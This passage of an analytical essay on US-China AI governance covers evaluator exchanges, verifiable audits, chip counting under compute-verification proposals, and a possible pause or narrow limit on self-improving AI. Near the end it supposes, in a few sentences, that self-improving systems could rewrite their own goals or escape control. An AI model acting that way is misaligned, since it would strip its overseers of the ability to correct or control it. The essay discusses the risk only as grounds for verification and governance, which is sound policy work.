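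Exchanging evaluators would solve that problem but create others. An American evaluator working daily in a Chinese laboratory would see its political filters and perhaps its work for the police or the army. A Chinese evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI could learn how to train better models, and American companies already accuse Chinese rivals of trying to copy theirs. Only governments that seriously feared losing control of AI would accept such an exchange, and even they would probably start with evaluators from a third country.

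Verifiable audits, whose reported results outsiders can check for themselves, might reduce the need for trust. Researchers are working, for example, on ways to prove that a developer trained a model on a particular set of data. Such a proof could show that a laboratory had told the truth about one model, but not that it had disclosed all its models.

### Counting chips

Developers need thousands of advanced chips to train the most powerful models, and large data centres are hard to hide. Compute verification relies on both facts to check whether a country is keeping to a limit on training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors might begin by counting the chips in each data centre, recording their type, and setting aside any site too weak for a large training run. They would then watch the remaining sites more closely.

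Monitoring those chips is difficult because most of them do useful work, such as answering customers' questions, and switching them all off would be very expensive. Inspectors would have to allow this work while making sure nobody was secretly training a large model. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over many small sites, so sites that inspectors had excluded could become dangerous when combined.

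*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks, so that one can catch what another misses. It covers problems such as hidden backdoors in hardware, operations that a developer runs twice, and protecting whistleblowers from their own governments. Party control obstructs whistleblower protection most directly. In China, an engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret data centre would risk prison, though an American who revealed a classified one could also be prosecuted.

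American secrecy also covers the chips themselves. Inspectors who learned enough about the hardware to trust it might also learn where it was vulnerable. Bucknall and colleagues mention devices that could measure a chip's use without depending on its detailed design. They suggest developing verification software openly and paying people to find its flaws, so that neither government could easily hide a backdoor in it.

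Compute verification depends on a shared fear of losing control, because without that fear the two countries would have no agreed limit to verify. Washington already tries to track Chinese computing power, but for a different reason. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that in November the American government said data centres would need a licence to rent more than a certain amount of computing power to Chinese clients. Beijing can easily see a further request to count chips as part of the same policy. The restrictions also push Chinese companies towards domestic chips, which American officials can't trace through Nvidia's sales records.

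Some Chinese and Western researchers are trying to separate the two purposes. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that verification could let the two countries cooperate on more cross-border risks, because each would be more confident that the other was keeping its promises. The paper, published on 24 November, shows that Chinese scholars can discuss verification with foreigners, but it is much weaker evidence that Beijing would open a data centre to inspectors.

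### A pause

A pause in building more capable AI is the only instrument here that requires both countries to give up the race itself, so it has to meet all the conditions in the model. It might also be worth less to China than to the United States, because it would preserve the American lead. If mutual restraint is worth 4 to China instead of 6, Beijing should accept only if the risk is above 12 per cent, or above 18 per cent once the same cost of inspection is included. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel covered by VOA that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

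Scientists from both countries have come closest to sharing the necessary fear. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes their joint warning that unsafe AI may pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". Neither government has signed anything as strong. But when Trump announced the joint guardrails, he said the technology "may be too super", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

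At the Hong Kong forum, Gao Wen, who co-wrote the 2021 warning about an intelligence explosion, rejected calls for a slowdown and said that "development is paramount". Gong Ke argued that evidence and market forces should set the pace, and described AI as an engineering system that people can control. Gao would still restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

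This is fairly close to Amodei's proposed speed limit on self-improving AI, although Gao is concerned with what a system can do and Amodei with how fast companies proceed. A narrow agreement on such systems would let both countries keep selling AI and using it in factories, so China would lose less than in a general pause. Both countries would still have to believe that self-improving AI could escape control.

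The Party's power over companies would help Beijing enforce any limit it agreed to. Convincing Washington that no state laboratory was secretly breaking the limit would be harder, and American military projects would raise the same doubt in Beijing. Counting chips wouldn't fully remove these doubts, because researchers could test methods of self-improvement on a small model before anyone started a large training run. Xue Lan, who chaired the Hong Kong discussion, pointed out that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it.
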